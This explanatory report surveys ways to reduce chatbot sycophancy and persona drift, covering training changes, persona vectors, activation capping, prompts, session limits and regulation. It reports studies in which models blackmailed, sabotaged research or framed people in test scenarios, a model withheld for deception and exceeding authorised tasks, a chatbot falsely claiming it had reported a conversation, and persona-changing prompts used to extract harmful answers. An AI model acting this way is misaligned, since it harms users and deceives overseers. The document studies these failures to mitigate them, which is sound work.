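To make a model behave as either company's document describes, a developer has to change the model's training, alter its activations while it runs, add instructions to the conversation, or control how people use the product. All of these can reduce sycophancy or persona drift, but a chatbot that adapts less to its user can also become colder, more rigid or less useful for fiction.

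### Rewarding agreement less

The most direct remedy is to change what training rewards. A developer can remove comparisons in which a flattering response won, add ones in which an honest correction won, or delete the lines in a rubric that reward validation. In the café example, reducing the weight on approval from 45% to 40% was enough to make the correction score higher.

Researchers disagree about how well training-stage fixes for sycophancy work. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) write in *FIGS* that nobody has yet established such a fix, because even carefully filtered data can produce sycophancy. For example, training on neutral comparisons made OLMo-3-7B more sycophantic.

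Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more optimistic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety tests. The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't trained for, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well.

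Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that the fixes "largely" preserved the models' general capability. But a model that trains in half an hour on one processor is much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude. The two papers may therefore both be right, if known methods work on small models and public tests but haven't been shown to solve the problem in a large commercial chatbot.

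*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy could also make a model less able to change its answer when it should. For example, if the woman with the café explains that her landlord has waived the first year's rent, the chatbot should withdraw its objection. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models on scenarios like this, in which the user supplies good new evidence. None of the models ever failed to update, even when instructed to put accuracy first. This suggests that such instructions don't stop models from updating, but retraining could have a different effect.

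### Finding a trait in the activations

A developer may not notice that new training data has made a model more sycophantic until users complain. *Persona vectors*, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, offer an earlier warning. To make one, researchers compare a model's average activations when its responses show a trait with its average activations when they don't:

$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

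A persona vector is calculated in much the same way as the Assistant Axis, but it isolates one trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Lu and colleagues report that developers can use persona vectors to detect changes in a model's character caused by further training. If a model's activations move along the sycophancy vector during training, the developer can stop and examine the data.

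Developers can also use the method to help prevent a model from learning sycophancy, an approach called preventative steering. They add the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during training. With the vector added, the model already produces the agreeable tone of the flawed examples, so training does less to build that tone into the weights. Developers stop adding the vector after training.

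The developer has to know which trait to look for, so the method would miss problems nobody had named. A vector may also capture more than the trait it is named for, just as Holmov and colleagues' edits to one trait often changed answers about others. Warmth and agreement often occur together in training text, so suppressing one could easily weaken the other.

### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

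An example of good behaviour shows a model what to do in one situation, but not why. Suppose a developer trains a model on conversations in which it points out that business plans leave out costs such as rent. The model might learn to be honest when people are about to lose money, or it might learn only to mention rent.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help, though they measured misconduct by agents rather than sycophancy. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and counted how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional situations, where it had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

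| Training material | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because in that material the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The researchers had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution as closely as possible, and without this step the rate rose to 19%.

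Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They think Claude had treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. Claude misbehaved less when the AI in the test was called Claude than when it had another name, which supports this explanation. On the Bayesian account, the new stories made a well-behaved AI the more probable character from the start. The same approach might also make a model less likely to play the lovesick machine.

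The training on situations similar to the test improved test scores but didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits, so it made the problem harder to see without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found another sign that explanations affect what a model learns. They trained models on documents about a set of principles before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

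These results are encouraging, but they may not be typical. Writing for an Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' attempts failed in this way. Others showed that good behaviour can carry over to new situations if the training material is right, but the researchers used older models and didn't measure flattery. A company that uses this kind of training to reduce sycophancy should therefore test the model on conversations quite unlike the training material.

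### Holding the persona in place

Lu and colleagues, who found the Assistant Axis, also used it to limit drift while a model is running. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum for the model's position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1. $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the model's position on the axis, and $\tau$ is the minimum.

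Suppose the model's position is 2 and the floor is 5. The difference is −3, which is less than 0, so the formula subtracts −3 times $v$ from the activations, which is the same as adding $3v$. Because $v$ has a length of 1, this raises the position by exactly 3, to 5. If the position had been 7, the difference would have been 2, and the formula would have changed nothing because the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0. The formula changes the activations only along the axis.

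The researchers applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of positions in a large collection of responses, some in the default persona and some in other roles. They report that an average response in the default persona lies at about that level, so the method probably nudges many ordinary responses too.

Researchers tested capping with 1,100 prompts designed to change the model's persona and get a harmful answer, for example by telling it that it was a violent extremist. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It didn't lower the models' performance on four benchmarks covering following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

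That still leaves many failures. Without capping, the prompts worked between 65% and 89% of the time across the study's three models, and a 60% cut would leave rates of 26% to 35%. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and floors, so a fresh set of prompts might show a smaller benefit.

They then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness and mentioned their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, it gave measured answers to the same messages and didn't encourage the delusion.

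#### The cost in fiction and emotional support

People don't always want the default persona. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from it, so capping might well make a novelist's villain sound more like the default. None of the four benchmarks measures creative writing. The floor also can't distinguish good characters from bad ones, because an angel and a demon are about equally far from the default.

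Capping still allows some role-play. When a user told the capped Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, it accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused the unethical requests. This might frustrate someone writing a thriller. A company could lower the floor in a tool for writers and leave it unchanged in a general chatbot, but people write fiction in general chatbots too.

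The evidence on emotional support is better. Emotional intelligence scores held up, and in the replayed conversations the capped models still offered comfort while suggesting contact with other people. But there were only a handful of these conversations, with simulated users, and Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped responses were the best possible. Losing a devoted companion character could hurt a lonely person who chose it, even if the new responses are wiser.

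Only someone with access to a model's activations can use this method. Lu and colleagues tested it on two open models, neither among the most capable, and describe using it in a real product as an open problem. But companies have a growing reason to try. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models write out less of their reasoning, developers will learn less about drift from reading it and will have to rely more on activations.

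### Asking for accuracy

A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model usually can't retrain the model or alter its activations, but it can write the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues measured the effect of prompts in 500 invented scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user and five replies. In an example they use to explain their scoring, a team leader is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and wants to write a complaint claiming, without evidence, that it was deliberate.

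Another model judged whether the chatbot had given the user unwarranted agreement or praise in each conversation and, separately, whether it had recognised what the user said about their feelings and circumstances. If the chatbot correctly says the colleague's intent is unproven but ignores the team leader's frustration, it passes the first test and fails the second.

The researchers tried three system prompts: an ordinary one, one that told the model to put accuracy first, and a balanced one that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. The table shows the results for two of the models.

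| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, balanced | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy prompt made all eight models less sycophantic but also colder, though for three the increase in coldness was too small to rule out chance. Nearly all the remaining sycophantic replies were mild, but about half of the cold ones were severe. With the ordinary prompt, Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 26.2%, but it was already cold or dismissive in 26.4% of the conversations that tested for this.

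A company that measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy prompt and might not realise that it had made the chatbot worse for people in distress. The balanced prompt reduced sycophancy less, but avoided almost all of the coldness in the four models tested. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training models to sound warm made them less accurate. Here, models were kind and fairly firm when instructed to be both.

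The balanced prompt had an advantage because the researchers had adjusted it by hand to score well under their own rules, and it may work less well in other conversations. The rates of sycophancy are also higher than a typical user would encounter, because the scenarios present the user's case persistently and, when the researchers had two versions of a scenario, they preferred one that another model had already failed.

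### Why some corrections last and others fade

A system prompt can lose influence as a conversation gets longer, so several researchers have tried repeating or adding instructions partway through. The improvements ranged from small to very large.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Without reminders, the models tended to lose the persona.

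- A two-sentence reminder to stay in character reduced the drift by 22% to 27%.
- Repeating the whole description of the student reduced it by 35% to 38%.
- A new instruction, written for that moment by another model that had checked which behaviours were fading, reduced it by 87%.

Sending reminders only after the persona had started to drift worked no better than sending them on a fixed schedule. Specifying exactly what to correct seems to matter more than timing. The checking model was given the student's scores on a list of 18 symptoms and wrote instructions to return them to their starting level. The researchers measured drift with the same list, so the 87% should be interpreted with some caution. This kind of reminder also takes more computation, because other models have to keep reading and scoring the conversation.

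*Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports a small test, with simulated users, of three ways to stop models from supporting delusions. Luthra told the model to be honest, told it that its replies had made the user more confident, or had it assess its own conduct. Each made the model object openly, but it was affirming the delusion again within a few turns of the user returning to the subject. The model could recognise the problem, since it criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them outside the conversation.

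By contrast, a 2026 Georgia Tech simulation reportedly found that an instruction cut responses that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. A figure like that can be compatible with Luthra's result, depending on when the responses are counted. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot starts with odds of 1 to 8 of affirming a delusion, and each user message doubles them. A correction then divides the odds by 16.

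| Point in the conversation | Odds of affirming | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| After six messages | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Right after the correction | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| One message later | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two messages later | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three messages later | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The correction appeared to reduce unwanted adaptation by more than 60% when measured in the next response, but hardly at all when measured after three messages.

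The experiments differ in other ways that probably matter. Leins and colleagues sent up to five reminders, and the simulated friend had no reason to argue with the reminders. Luthra's simulated users went straight back to the delusion after the correction. By then the context also contained many responses in which the model had agreed with the user. Luthra suspects these outweighed the correction, though the experiment didn't test this. That explanation would fit the replays of Mythos 5's cyberattack, where the effect of a reminder also faded quickly.

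If that explanation is right, an instruction at the start has an advantage over a later one because it can prevent the first agreeable response. A developer who intervenes later will probably have to repeat the correction. Starting a new conversation might work even better, because it removes the earlier responses.

Users can reduce sycophancy by rephrasing a statement as a question. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content phrased as questions, statements, beliefs and firm convictions. The models were more sycophantic when the user didn't ask a question, sounded certain, or began the claim with "I believe". Telling a model to turn the statement into a question before answering helped more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

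Tom could apply this by replacing "My brother has always put himself first" with "Was it selfish of my brother to work that evening?" He would only have to remember to do this, which is hardest when he is angry. A developer could have the software do it for him, but some statements aren't requests for a verdict. The widow who asked the chatbot just to listen, for example, wouldn't want it to treat her grief as a question.

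### Forgetting and stopping

Turning off a memory feature completely removes one source of unwanted adaptation, but the user also loses useful notes, such as one about a nut allergy. Deleting individual notes is more precise, but users usually can't tell which ones are causing the problem.

A company could keep its notes about users but change how its tool uses them. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems often returned notes when none were relevant, so retrieving fewer should help. Dropping the instruction to personalize might help too. However, stricter retrieval will sometimes miss a useful note.

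Session limits, which cap the length of a conversation, would probably help in the worst cases. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 589 conversation histories from 18 people, drawn from real episodes of psychological harm. Longer histories substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, and larger or newer models weren't consistently safer.

A strict limit, like the five turns that Microsoft imposed on Bing, also interrupts people who are fixing a program or working through a tax return. For many such tasks, users needn't lose much, because they can write a complete summary and start a new conversation. The models that Laban and colleagues tested did well when they got everything in one message. Users are safer writing the summary themselves, because one written by the chatbot may carry its earlier mistakes and flattery into the new conversation.

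A session limit might not have stopped someone like Allan Brooks, who could have opened a new conversation and pasted in his theory. The new conversation would at least have given him one response that didn't build on the previous fifty reassurances, but he might have lost even that benefit if the memory feature had saved a note about his supposed discovery. Session limits and memory controls therefore need to work together.

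### Checks before and after launch

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised new tests for sycophancy and changes to how it launches models. It said that problems of personality, reliability and deception could now block a launch, even if nobody could measure them perfectly and users in A/B tests liked the model. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions, list known limitations when it announced an update, and let some volunteers try certain models early.

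These promises address the actual mistake, which was to let good ratings outweigh the testers' doubts. But they could delay a good model if the testers' hunch is wrong. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems were deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, not flattery, but the decision shows that the company will hold back a model over its behaviour. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

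A launch test has to resemble the conversations in which sycophancy occurs. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test with a single question and answer would have missed almost all of them. Failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in those about science and technology, so a company that tests mainly on factual questions will underestimate sycophancy.

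Models from different companies behave very differently with vulnerable users. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test by researchers in New York and London in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT were more cautious. A test with one simulated user isn't enough to rank the models, but it suggests that companies can do a good deal about the problem if they try.

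Some delusional spirals will still start after launch. The researchers who studied the 19 users' transcripts suggest that developers could test how readily a model supports these spirals, and add filters that flag harmful conversations as they happen (Stanford, 2026). The researchers acknowledge that privacy is an obstacle. People tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else, and may stop if they think an employee will read them.

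False alarms are another drawback. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a spiral, and that a filter catches 90% of spirals but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real spirals and 999 harmless conversations, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. That would be acceptable if a warning only made the chatbot more careful or suggested a break, but such a warning would be a poor basis for locking an account or calling someone's family.

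One of Adler's recommendations has almost no downside. He argues that companies shouldn't let a chatbot mislead users about what the product can do, as ChatGPT did when it told Brooks it had reported their conversation. A company can fix that with accurate information in the system prompt and a button that sends a report.

### What regulators ask for

In December 2025, 42 American attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about sycophantic and delusional responses. They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits that the auditors could publish without the company's approval, and a procedure for notifying users who had received harmful responses. The letter wasn't legally binding, but attorneys general can sue, and several states have since done so.

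New laws on companion chatbots mostly require reminders and safety procedures rather than limits on how the chatbots adapt. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a person. Companies must also have a procedure for responding when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. California's law, in effect since January 2026, has a similar requirement for suicide and self-harm. It also requires companies to remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours, and it lets people sue if a violation injures them. China also has rules in force, and a draft from December 2025 called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

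The crisis procedures address a real failure, since the chatbots in Moore, Anthis and colleagues' transcripts sometimes encouraged self-harm. The reminders that a chatbot isn't human will probably do less. Brooks knew he was talking to ChatGPT, and advice influenced Cheng and colleagues' participants just as much when they were told it came from an AI. Neither American law requires a warning that the chatbot tends to take the user's side.

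Lawmakers have an understandable reason for not regulating sycophancy directly. An inspector can check whether a reminder appeared after three hours, but would need to know the facts of Tom and Daniel's quarrel to decide whether a chatbot had agreed too much with either of them. Compulsory testing would avoid this problem, because a regulator could require companies to publish their failure rates without ruling on individual conversations. The tests would also have to measure coldness, or companies could meet the requirement with something like Pulipaka and colleagues' accuracy prompt.
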